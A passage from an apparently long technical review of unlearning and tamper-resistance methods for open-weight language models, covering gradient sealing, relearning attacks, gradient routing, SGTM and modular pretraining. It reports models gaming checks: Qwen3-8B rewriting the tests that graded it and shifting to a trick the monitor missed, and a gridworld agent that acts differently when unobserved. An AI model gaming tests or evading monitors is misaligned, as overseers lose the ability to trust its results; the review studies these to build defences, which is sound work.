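The sealed model finished lowest because it started lowest, and it gained more during the attack than the other two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that the sealed model learned more slowly. The undefended model also learned very little from the attack, so the comparison mainly reflects how far each method had suppressed the answers beforehand.

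Measurements of the gates may explain why the seal did so little. On the attacker's text, GSU lowered the average size of the slope at the chosen gates only from 0.400 to 0.308, and pre-activations were below −4 at only 3.35 percent of positions. After the attack, the slope had risen to 0.374. The chosen gates made up 5 percent of the neurons in four of the 24 layers, or less than 1 percent of all MLP neurons. Completely blocking 10 percent of the neurons in every layer had reduced learning by only a quarter, so a partial seal on far fewer gates was unlikely to stop it.

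GSU left the models able to learn other things. After fine-tuning on economics, three sealed models had validation losses within 0.005 of their undefended counterparts. When Li and colleagues then attacked the sealed Qwen3.5-2B model, extraction strength reached 5.06 percent, compared with 6.50 percent for the undefended model after the same economics training.

### Hazardous knowledge and stronger attacks

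For WMDP, the model already had the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues split the biology and cybersecurity texts in half, applied GSU to Zephyr-7B with one half and fine-tuned on the other. After 125 steps, accuracy on the biology questions was 34.13 percent with GSU, 34.83 with RMU and 65.36 with no defence. On the cybersecurity questions, it was 30.23 percent with GSU, 31.08 with NPO and 43.83 with no defence. GSU's advantage over RMU in biology is about nine of the 1,273 questions in a single run.

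The attack also restored very little after any of the methods. No defended model improved by much more than one percentage point between the average of the first three checkpoints and step 125. The attack updated all the weights at a single learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which may have been too low. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate when attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After RMU, accuracy on the biology questions passed 60 percent within about 40 steps at every rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ upwards, but did not reach that level in 510 steps at $10^{-6}$. The models and attacks differ, but GSU needs testing at several learning rates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that, across the field, attackers have consistently undone the best safeguards within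 dozens of steps, and that the safeguards that last longer tend to damage general knowledge and fluency.

Li and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the seal. Such an attacker could repeat the search on a copy to find the likely gates, then edit their key vectors to bring the pre-activations back up. Lee, Bai and colleagues revived GPT-2's toxic neurons with a similar edit. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a related defence that inserts a fixed layer to block gradients from harmful inputs. It depends on a protected component that users can't remove or retrain, so it doesn't suit a fully open release.

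### Resistance without removal, and removal without resistance

In the comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, one of the researchers ranks three goals from weakest to strongest: suppressing behaviour, removing it from the weights, and resisting any fine-tuning attack. A model can achieve either of the last two without the other, although the ranking suggests that resistance includes removal.

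*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, to show that a removed capability can still be easy to relearn. The model outputs $abX$, where $X$ is 1 or −1 and the right answer is $X$. If the developer releases it with $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$, it always outputs zero, which reveals nothing about the answer. A single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, where the model is always right. But at $(0, 0)$ both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

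They also slowed learning in a model from which no knowledge had been removed. Attention uses dot products between queries and keys, so multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ changes the gradients but not the model's output. They rescaled the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* this way and fine-tuned both on WMDP biology questions with plain stochastic gradient descent. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model took 125 steps to reach 60 percent accuracy on the training questions, and the filtered one took 150. Rescaling with $\alpha = 1/24$ raised the unfiltered model's count to 225 steps, while $\alpha = 8$ lowered the filtered model's to 125.

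Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own. Their results on held-out questions are less clear, because the rescaled filtered model reached 54.0 percent and the original unfiltered model reached 60.0 percent. Still, the experiment makes every relearning test harder to interpret, because slow recovery may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the gradients are badly scaled for the attacker's optimizer. Testers can help distinguish these two explanations by trying several learning rates and rescalings.

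A model trained without the forget data is a standard for judging removal, but training can make a model even more resistant to relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch on web text after filtering out the most medical documents. Every 50 steps, they added a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the loss of an unfiltered one. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training multiplied the requirement by only 1.47. The gradient ascent steps reduced general performance only slightly, and their advantage over filtering alone grew with model size.

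Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of what the model saw in pre-training, and a determined attacker could easily train on that many. In earlier work, Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo a broad class of methods that slow fine-tuning, and that the work required grows linearly with the size of the model.

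## Gradient routing: confining a capability to one region during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can choose a region of the network in advance, make a capability form there, and delete the region afterwards, so they don't have to search for the components that hold the capability. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to do this. The network trains on all the data and uses all its parts for every prediction, but the developer controls which parts learn from which examples.

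### A backward pass that depends on the data

Picture the network's computation as a graph, in which each node computes a value and passes it along edges to the nodes that use it. In ordinary backpropagation, the derivative of the loss with respect to a node $v$ is a sum over all the nodes $u$ that take $v$ as input. Gradient routing multiplies each term in that sum by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ for every training example $i$:

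$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks a routed derivative. The recursion starts at the loss, whose routed derivative is 1, and works backwards. If every weight $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient along an edge, and a negative weight reverses its sign. Fading backpropagation is the special case in which every edge into a later MLP has the same weight $c$ for every example.

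Nobody sets a weight for every edge and every example. In practice, a developer masks the outputs of a few layers and uses one mask for forget data and another for retain data. In PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output and `detach()` is a stop-gradient. As in fading backpropagation, the forward pass is unchanged and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by a factor, which in this case is the mask.

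Suppose a layer has one original neuron and one that the developer added. Each multiplies the input $x$ by its own weight, and the layer outputs the sum. The original weight is 0.5, the added one is 0.1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

Suppose a forget token has $x = 2$ and a target of 2.2. The output is 1.2, so the error is −1, and the ordinary slope for each weight is $-1 \times 2 = -2$. The mask for forget tokens is 0 at the original neuron and 1 at the added one, so only the added weight rises, by 0.2. The next token is a retain token with $x = 1$ and a target of 1.3. The output is now 0.8, so the slope is −0.5 for both weights. The mask for retain tokens is 1 everywhere, so both weights rise by 0.05.

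| | Original weight | Added weight | Output, forget token | Output, retain token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| After the forget token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| After the retain token | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| After deleting the added neuron | 0.55 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

Deleting the added neuron removes everything the layer learned from the forget token. It also damages the output for the retain token, because the added neuron learned from both tokens.

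A mask on activations affects the gradients only of parameters that come before it in the forward pass. In a real MLP, masking a neuron's activation stops a forget token from updating the neuron's key vector, but the value vector comes after the mask and still receives its gradient. Attention layers and unmasked MLPs also learn from forget tokens as usual. The confinement is therefore far from complete, and experiments are needed to determine whether it works.

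### A split image code and a dimension for California

The first demonstration used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from it. Cloud and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, with a code of 32 numbers. Gradients from images of digits 0 to 4 could pass only through one half of the code, and gradients from images of digits 5 to 9 only through the other.

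To check the split, they trained a new decoder on the second half of the code alone, without letting its gradients reach the encoder. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time. They also trained an ordinary autoencoder only on digits 5 to 9. A decoder for its code had an error of 0.08 on both groups, although the encoder had never seen digits 0 to 4. All ten digits are made of the same strokes, so filtering the data would not have removed the ability to encode digits 0 to 4.

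Routing produced the split only when combined with a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code. With such a penalty but no routing, an autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9 had an error of 0.11 on those digits and 0.27 on digits 0 to 4. When the autoencoder trained on all the digits, the penalty alone did not produce a split, and the error was 0.13 for both groups. Routing also produced a similar split in an image classifier with 100 classes, but accuracy fell significantly.

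The second demonstration used a 303-million-parameter language model and a single token, "California". Wherever "California" was the next token, the gradient could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token whose score depended most heavily on that dimension relative to other dimensions. The next few tokens included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although only "California" had been routed. Further down, the list of 300 tokens also contained "timeout" and "villain".

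Changing this one number during the forward pass steered the model towards California. Four of the five printed samples mention the state, though one wrongly describes its wine industry as the third largest industry in Florida, and the fifth is about the nervous system. The experiment shows that related concepts gathered in the chosen dimension, but it didn't include deleting that dimension to test what the model still knew about California.

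### Expand, Route, Ablate

For unlearning, Cloud and colleagues turned routing into a procedure with three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA):

1. Expand: before training, add randomly initialised neurons to the MLPs of some target layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch on all the data. On forget tokens, reduce the gradient at the original neurons of the target layers, possibly to below zero, and leave it at full strength for the added neurons. On retain tokens, change nothing.
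3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

They chose MLP neurons partly because of earlier evidence that factual information is stored in MLPs. Routing to attention heads instead caused a large drop, after the deletion, in the performance the model was meant to retain. Masking requires little computation, since it adds only one multiplication per masked activation. The larger burden is that the developer has to plan the removal before pre-training. They also tried to use the procedure to fine-tune existing models, but it didn't work.

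### Removing trees from children's stories

The main test used a 28-million-parameter transformer and 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story with the word "tree", "forest" or "woodland", singular or plural, which came to 20 percent of the training data. The first five of the model's eight layers each received 64 extra neurons.

The strength of a token's routing depended on how much more often the token appeared in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree" never appeared in a retain story, so it was routed at full strength, with a weight of −0.75 at the original neurons. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories, and its weight was about 0.27. "Mom" had a weight close to 1, so it trained the network almost normally.

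With a weight of zero, the original neurons would learn nothing from the word "tree". At −0.75, their gradient has the opposite sign, so they learn to make the word less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely. The method therefore includes some gradient ascent. Cloud and colleagues worried that this "tug of war", rather than confinement of knowledge, might explain the rise in forget loss after the deletion. In a preliminary check, they compared the ablated model with one trained only on retain stories. On forget stories, the ablated model had lower loss on the routed tokens and higher loss on the other tokens, which is the reverse of what they would expect if the method only made the routed words less likely.

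They compared ERA with data filtering, RMU and a method based on DEMix, an architecture that replaces each MLP with separate "expert" MLPs for different kinds of data. They used one expert for forget stories and the other for everything else, then deleted the forget expert after training. To simulate imperfect labelling, they also labelled only some of the forget stories and treated the rest as retain stories. To test relearning, they trained each model on 64 forget stories and recorded its lowest loss on new forget stories.

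When labels were incomplete, ERA raised forget loss the most, both before and after relearning. With half the forget stories labelled, ERA raised the loss by about 0.5 and filtering by 0.3, according to estimates in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. With a quarter labelled, the rises were about 0.25 and 0.15. Filtering does poorly here because the model can still learn about trees from the unlabelled tree stories, which stay in the training data.

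With full labelling, ERA compares less well with other methods. RMU had the highest forget loss at first, but relearning reversed most of the increase, and data filtering was the most robust. ERA had a higher forget loss than RMU after relearning, but it had also damaged the model in general. When Cloud and colleagues corrected for this damage, the two methods performed equally well. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either alone. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024), who supervised the project, describes ERA as slightly worse than filtering and much better than RMU, apparently based on the uncorrected losses.

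Retain loss rose with the amount of data routed, so better labelling made the model worse at ordinary stories after the deletion. A control model with the same extra neurons, deletion and fine-tuning but no routing lost almost no performance, which shows that the routing caused both the forgetting and the higher retain loss.

The sample stories show the damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model trained without forget stories treats the tree as a character named Bob and sends him to buy thread. It hasn't learned what an oak tree is, but it writes in sentences. The ERA model writes garbled text in which squirrels sit on a branch, so it has kept some associations with trees and lost some grammar. Its text is garbled even when the opening doesn't mention trees. Its story about a kind girl named Lily contains "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

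### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. To ensure the model saw some virology, they mixed in about half of the biology papers that accompany WMDP as a forget set. They routed just 20 tokens, including "COVID", "RNA", "virus", "bacteria", "cell" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. This time the weight at the original neurons was almost zero, so the tug of war should have been negligible.

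| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deleting the 80 neurons per layer hurt the model's performance on general text more than on the biology papers. The region clearly held much more than virology, as expected from the two-neuron example, because all the general text had trained it too. The difference between the two kinds of text appeared only after the next two stages. The team fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps, then trained it for 20 steps on two examples from the biology papers and recorded the lowest loss on other papers.

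At that point, the loss on the papers was 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for general text. The typical correct token had become about 17 percent less likely in the papers and 3 percent less likely in general text. The rise was nearly as large with the 20 routed tokens left out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than how likely the model was to write "virus".

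Retraining on two examples can show that the loss doesn't return to its earlier level after very little training, as it might if the deletion had only disturbed an otherwise intact mechanism. But this doesn't establish that virology is harder to relearn than general text, because the two retraining stages used very different amounts of data. The repair stage used 4,096 different passages of general text, about four million tokens, whereas the relearning stage repeated the same two examples. A model soon starts to memorise two examples and then stops improving on other papers. Some of the gap between 0.182 and 0.032 may therefore come from unequal retraining.

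A fairer test is to retrain the ablated model on its original mixture, which includes some of the biology papers. After this retraining, the loss on general text was almost as low as before the deletion, but the loss on the papers was still about 0.1 higher than before the deletion. This suggests that the effect is real but smaller.

Neither version's results provide much evidence about resistance to a determined attacker. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while the virology test used two examples. The virology test also had no comparison model trained without the biology papers, and it measured loss, not the ability to answer WMDP's questions. An increase in loss of 0.1 or 0.2 could mean that dangerous details were removed, or just that the model became worse at predicting how scientists write.

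### An agent with a removable module

A developer might also want to remove a tendency that they can't always observe. Cloud and colleagues tested this in a small reinforcement learning experiment. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a diamond and another a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either. The developer wants it to go to the diamond. But in most episodes the developer can see only that the agent reached one of the two, not which one, and the agent can tell from the start which squares the developer can check.

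The agent's network has two expert modules, $E_D$ for diamonds and $E_G$ for ghosts. A gate $\Gamma$ between 0 and 1 mixes their outputs for each state $s$:

$$\Gamma(s)\,E_D(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_G(s)$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either square, so the reward doesn't discourage it from reaching ghosts. If the developer can see that the agent reached the diamond, stop-gradients confine the update to the diamond expert, and an additional loss trains the gate to favour that expert. If the developer can see that the agent reached a ghost, the same method is applied to the ghost expert. When the developer can't see which square the agent reached, both experts and the gate learn as usual. After training, the developer sets the gate to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert.

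With 5 percent of squares under oversight, the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained by the two competing methods with 30 percent. One of those methods rewarded the agent for reaching any square except a ghost that the developer could see. That agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to walk into nearby ones otherwise. The other method discarded every episode whose outcome the developer couldn't see. Below 40 percent oversight, its agent never learned the best route, however long it trained.

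The first competitor reached its best performance early in training, then got worse as it learned to exploit the missing oversight. If the developer keeps some of the labelled episodes for testing and saves the version of the agent that does best on them, this method roughly matches gradient routing, although it does slightly worse at 1 percent oversight. The routed agent almost never headed for a ghost, but it hadn't learned to avoid them either, so it would walk into one that stood on the shortest path to the diamond.

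In this example, removing a tendency was easy because either expert could control the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues point out that this may not be true in other cases. The remaining modules must handle situations that the deleted one used to handle, and they may do so badly. A developer who has removed a capability can fix this with more training, but more training might bring back a removed tendency.

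*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to language models that cheat during reinforcement learning. Its method, GRAFT, freezes a pre-trained model and adds two sets of neurons to every MLP. An automatic monitor flags some of the attempts in which the model cheats. Flagged attempts update only the first set of neurons, while all other attempts update both. The developer deletes the first set after training.

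In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor recognised only one way of doing so. When flagged attempts were penalised, the model stopped using that trick and switched to another, which the monitor couldn't detect, in about 26 percent of attempts. GRAFT didn't penalise the first trick, so training didn't push the full model towards a second. The full model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts, but almost never did after the deletion. When cheating was impossible, the model left after the deletion had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's.

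### The absorption hypothesis

If a developer can label the dangerous data, they could just leave it out, so gradient routing is most useful when the labels are incomplete. It then has to confine what the model learns from unlabelled examples as well. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Routing labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider range of data.
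2. Those features also take part in predictions on related examples that nobody labelled, and make the errors smaller.
3. With less error to correct, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features again.

The two-neuron layer shows how the last two steps could work. Suppose routed training has raised the added weight to 0.6 while the original stays at 0.5. The layer now outputs the target value, 2.2, for the forget token. If the same token appears without a label, training could update both weights, but neither changes because the error is zero.

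DEMix lacks this protection because only one expert in each layer takes part in a forward pass, so the forget expert can't reduce the error on a token sent to the retain expert. In the example, an unlabelled forget token goes to the retain expert alone, which outputs 1.0. The error is −1.2, and a single step raises the original weight by 0.24. In the story experiment, deleting the forget expert caused unlearning only when every forget story had a label. With partial labels, the remaining expert was better at forget stories than the full model because it had trained on far more text.

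The example overstates how well absorption works, because it assumes that the labelled tokens have trained the added neuron before any unlabelled ones arrive. If instead half the forget tokens have labels, they arrive in random order, and both weights start at zero, the added neuron learns from every forget token and the original neuron learns only from the unlabelled half. The original neuron then ends up with a third of the capability. That is still better than filtering, where it would learn the whole capability from the unlabelled half. But the story model has 64 added neurons among many more original ones, so by the same arithmetic most of the capability would end up outside the region.

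For absorption to be strong, the added neurons must therefore learn faster than their neighbours. They plausibly would, because the gradients of a neuron's key and value vectors depend on what it already does. A neuron that already fires on trees and writes something useful about them would improve faster than one starting from nothing. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it, but they did not measure this.

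All four language-model and gridworld experiments fit the hypothesis. Routing "California" brought other states into the same region, the virology loss rose on tokens outside the 20, and the diamond expert worked on squares without oversight. The story experiment is the most direct test, because the unlabelled stories were a random sample and filtering provides a baseline. But some of its rise in forget loss comes from general damage to the model, and some may come from the negative weight, which has no equivalent in filtering.

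Ward and colleagues distinguish two effects that the three steps combine. The first, which they call inoculation, is that an unlabelled example may produce a smaller update overall because the full model already predicts it well. They reserve the word "absorption" for the second, which is that a smaller share of the update may go to the part that the developer keeps. In some cases among their six simplest tasks, the full model used tricks throughout training that the monitor couldn't see, and deleting the first set of neurons still suppressed these tricks, so something protected the remaining neurons. But in exploratory experiments, the gradients did not separate strongly between the two sets, and Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. *Beyond Data Filtering*, which uses a 2025 variant of gradient routing that masks the gradients of selected weights, has more evidence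 on how well the method tolerates missing labels.

A comment on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raises a different problem. The gradient from a forget token passes through the added neurons to earlier layers, which then learn to produce inputs that are useful to those neurons. Part of the capability could end up in these earlier layers and remain after the added neurons are deleted. The commenter suggests a stop-gradient between the added neurons and the earlier layers. This would block the gradient that passes through the added neurons, but the gradient along the residual stream would still reach the earlier layers.

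### What the method costs

Cloud and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the settings. Forgetting and retained performance are both affected by which tokens a developer routes, how large the region is, which layers contain it and how far the gradient is reduced elsewhere. Trying many combinations on a large model takes a lot of compute, because each one needs its own pre-training run. They also routed tokens without regard to context. This works well enough for "virus", but a word like "cell" means something else in a text about prisons or spreadsheets, and no particular token indicates deception.

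The post that introduced the method, also titled *Gradient Routing*, says the approach is most likely to fail because of lost performance. It suggests that the large rise in retain loss comes from a flaw in how ERA applies routing. That seems likely for the activation masks, since they also change what every earlier layer learns. If so, a better mask could reduce the damage.

Entanglement is harder to fix. Two capabilities are entangled when they depend on the same computation, much as all ten digits share the same strokes. Dual-use knowledge in biology and in software security is entangled in this way. Training pushes the network to learn a computation once and reuse it, so keeping the capabilities separate means working against that pressure. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one entangled capability may necessarily harm the other. They claim only that routing could improve this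 tradeoff by confining a narrower set of features than a data filter would have to remove to achieve the same effect.

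## Masking parameter gradients and training removable modules

In *Expand, Route, Ablate*, the masks that confined a capability also changed what the rest of the network learned and reduced its general performance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose a less disruptive method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Gradients pass through the whole network as usual, and SGTM masks the parameter gradients just before the optimizer updates the weights. A later method builds on SGTM to train several removable modules at once, so a developer can give different users different versions of one model.

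### How SGTM works

Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted capability. The developer also sorts the training data into three parts:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
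| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero. Training on the labelled retain data prepares the network for this, because the network has to predict that data without the reserved weights. Only some of the retain data needs a confident label. In the main experiments, 10 or 25 percent was labelled and the rest went into the unlabelled part.

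A single MLP neuron outside the reserved region, with every vector shrunk to one number, shows the advantage over masking activations. Suppose the neuron has input $x = 2$, key $k = 1.5$ and value $v = 0.5$, so its activation after a ReLU is $s = 3$. If a forget example produces a gradient of $g = -1$ at the neuron's output, the gradient is $sg = -3$ for the value and $gvx = -1$ for the key. The neuron also passes $gvk = -0.75$ back to earlier layers, where it is added to the $-1$ that flows back along the residual stream.

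| | Slope for the value | Slope for the key | Gradient reaching earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −3 | −1 | −1.75 |
| Activation mask | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Parameter mask | 0 | 0 | −1.75 |

The activation mask lets the neuron's value learn and also sends the wrong gradient to earlier layers, including any reserved neurons there that are supposed to learn the capability. The parameter mask stops both of the neuron's weights from learning and leaves all other gradients correct.

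Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers, so part of the capability might form in earlier layers and survive the deletion. SGTM addresses this by masking all layers, at least for labeled examples.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. They moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled data to imitate an imperfect classifier. They compared SGTM with the older activation masks and with data filtering, which means training on everything except the labelled Spanish stories.

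Deleting weights can make some tokens extremely unlikely, which inflates the forget loss. To guard against this, the team trained a small correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss.

Filtering quickly lost its effect when it missed even a few Spanish stories. Whenever some stories were unlabelled, SGTM ended with a higher Spanish loss than filtering or activation masks. Its English loss was lower than with activation masks but higher than with filtering. When 1 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish ability as perfect filtering, and its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80 percent of the way through training. So SGTM mainly helps when a classifier misses some of the data it should catch, and it somewhat reduces general performance.

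To measure how much Spanish got past the mask, the team trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This told them how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss. They define leakage as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled forget tokens seen during SGTM training}}$$

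With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, had higher leakage. If the trend continues, larger models would tolerate labelling errors better.

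These figures may be too favourable, though. The team left out the correction for unlikely tokens when measuring leakage, so part of the high Spanish loss could be superficial. Spanish also shares few words with English, so it should be far easier to confine than virology, which shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology.

### Evidence for absorption

This low leakage suggests that the reserved weights learned most of the unlabelled Spanish, as the absorption hypothesis predicts. To test this more directly, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels and ran new stories through it without masks. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the reserved weights and the rest.

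Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. The relative gradients from Spanish stories were also larger in the reserved weights than in the rest of the network. This supports the idea that further updates from Spanish text tend to go to a region already specialised in Spanish, even when the text is unlabelled.

The result for the other weights is less reassuring because their gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish would still have changed them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size, which would explain why so little Spanish leaked. The test also used a model that had already separated the languages with the help of complete labels, so it does not show whether a region would specialise equally well when many labels are missing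 from the start.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's topic classifier placed under biology, about 3.7 percent of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block. They added no artificial labelling errors, because articles on medicine or geography already contain some biology.

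They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak one removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others, so they saw more text on the remaining subjects. At any level of general performance, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. The higher loss was spread over many tokens and did not come from a few extreme ones. The results were similar for articles on the military and warfare.

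To make the losses easier to interpret, the team converted each one into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. On biology, SGTM matched an ordinary model trained with only 1 percent of the compute, compared with 4 or 5 percent for the filters. On the related subjects, the equivalent loss of compute was 38 percent for SGTM, 7 percent for the weak filter and 67 percent for the strict one. SGTM therefore kept a good deal of knowledge of medicine and chemistry that strict filtering would have removed.

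On general subjects, SGTM did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5 percent less compute, although the paper also gives the figure as 6 percent. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one because they had trained on more general text. Their advantage was equivalent to 10 percent more compute with the weak filter and 15 percent with the other. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's shortfall is therefore closer to 14 percent, since $0.95/1.10 \approx 0.86$. Activation masks did far worse, ending training with about the same losses as the weakly filtered model had after a fifth of its training.

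### Relearning biology

Surprisingly, the SGTM model does worse on biology than a model trained without the biology articles. The reserved weights may also have absorbed biology from articles on other subjects, which would be an advantage over filtering. Alternatively, deleting those weights may have damaged the model somewhat, making its knowledge of biology look worse than it was. A relearning test helps distinguish these explanations.

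Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of each model on equal parts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the ordinary model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or SGTM. To undo strict filtering or SGTM this way, an attacker would need roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained, which was about 137 million tokens.

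Some of SGTM's resistance could come from its slightly weaker general performance. To test this, the team stopped training the filtered models early, when they were no better than the SGTM model at general subjects, and fine-tuned them in the same way. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weak filter, and was ahead of the strict filter only for about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster at first than the weak filter's, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed. SGTM therefore seems to resist relearning about as well as leaving out the labelled biology articles.

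Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured only loss. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The researchers expect that a model trained with SGTM, like one trained on filtered data, could still use hazardous information in its prompt.

### Training several modules at once

Training with SGTM produces two models, one before the deletion and one after, so a developer could give the full version to vetted researchers. But the full version of the Wikipedia model was poor at biology, matching an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. Presumably one head and 64 neurons per block were too little to learn the subject well. Reserving 256 neurons, and letting biology text update the embeddings and the MLPs' output matrices too, raised the figure to 70 percent. With these changes, the deletion removed somewhat less biology than filtering did.

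Getting both versions right is the main aim of gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They work mostly at the company AE Studio and developed the method with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. GRAM adds several small MLPs, called modules, beside the main MLP in each block, with one module per dual-use subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the layer, its output is

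$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on. To remove a subject, the developer switches off or deletes its module in every block.

During training, a batch of virology text switches on the virology module and always updates it. Three settings control the rest:

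- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on each dual-use subject. In the main experiment, the team drew on these subjects three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that a dual-use batch also updates the shared weights, which include the main MLP, the attention layers and the embeddings. Raising it lets the shared weights learn more from virology text, but then less of the virology is removable.
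- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text also switches on and trains one randomly chosen module. This gets the shared weights used to working both with and without modules.

Unlike SGTM, GRAM can let labelled dual-use text update the shared weights, which the developer will keep. The main experiment used an auxiliary spread of 0.5, so the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches.

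### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues also convert losses into compute. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve, $L(s)$, to its loss on each subject after $s$ training steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any particular loss. If a model has loss $\ell$ and the baseline ends with loss $\ell_{\text{base}}$, the compute ratio is

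$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

Suppose the baseline's loss follows $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.1}$ for 10,000 steps and ends at 3.98. Another model has a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached at step 5,000, so that model's compute ratio is 5,000/10,000 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

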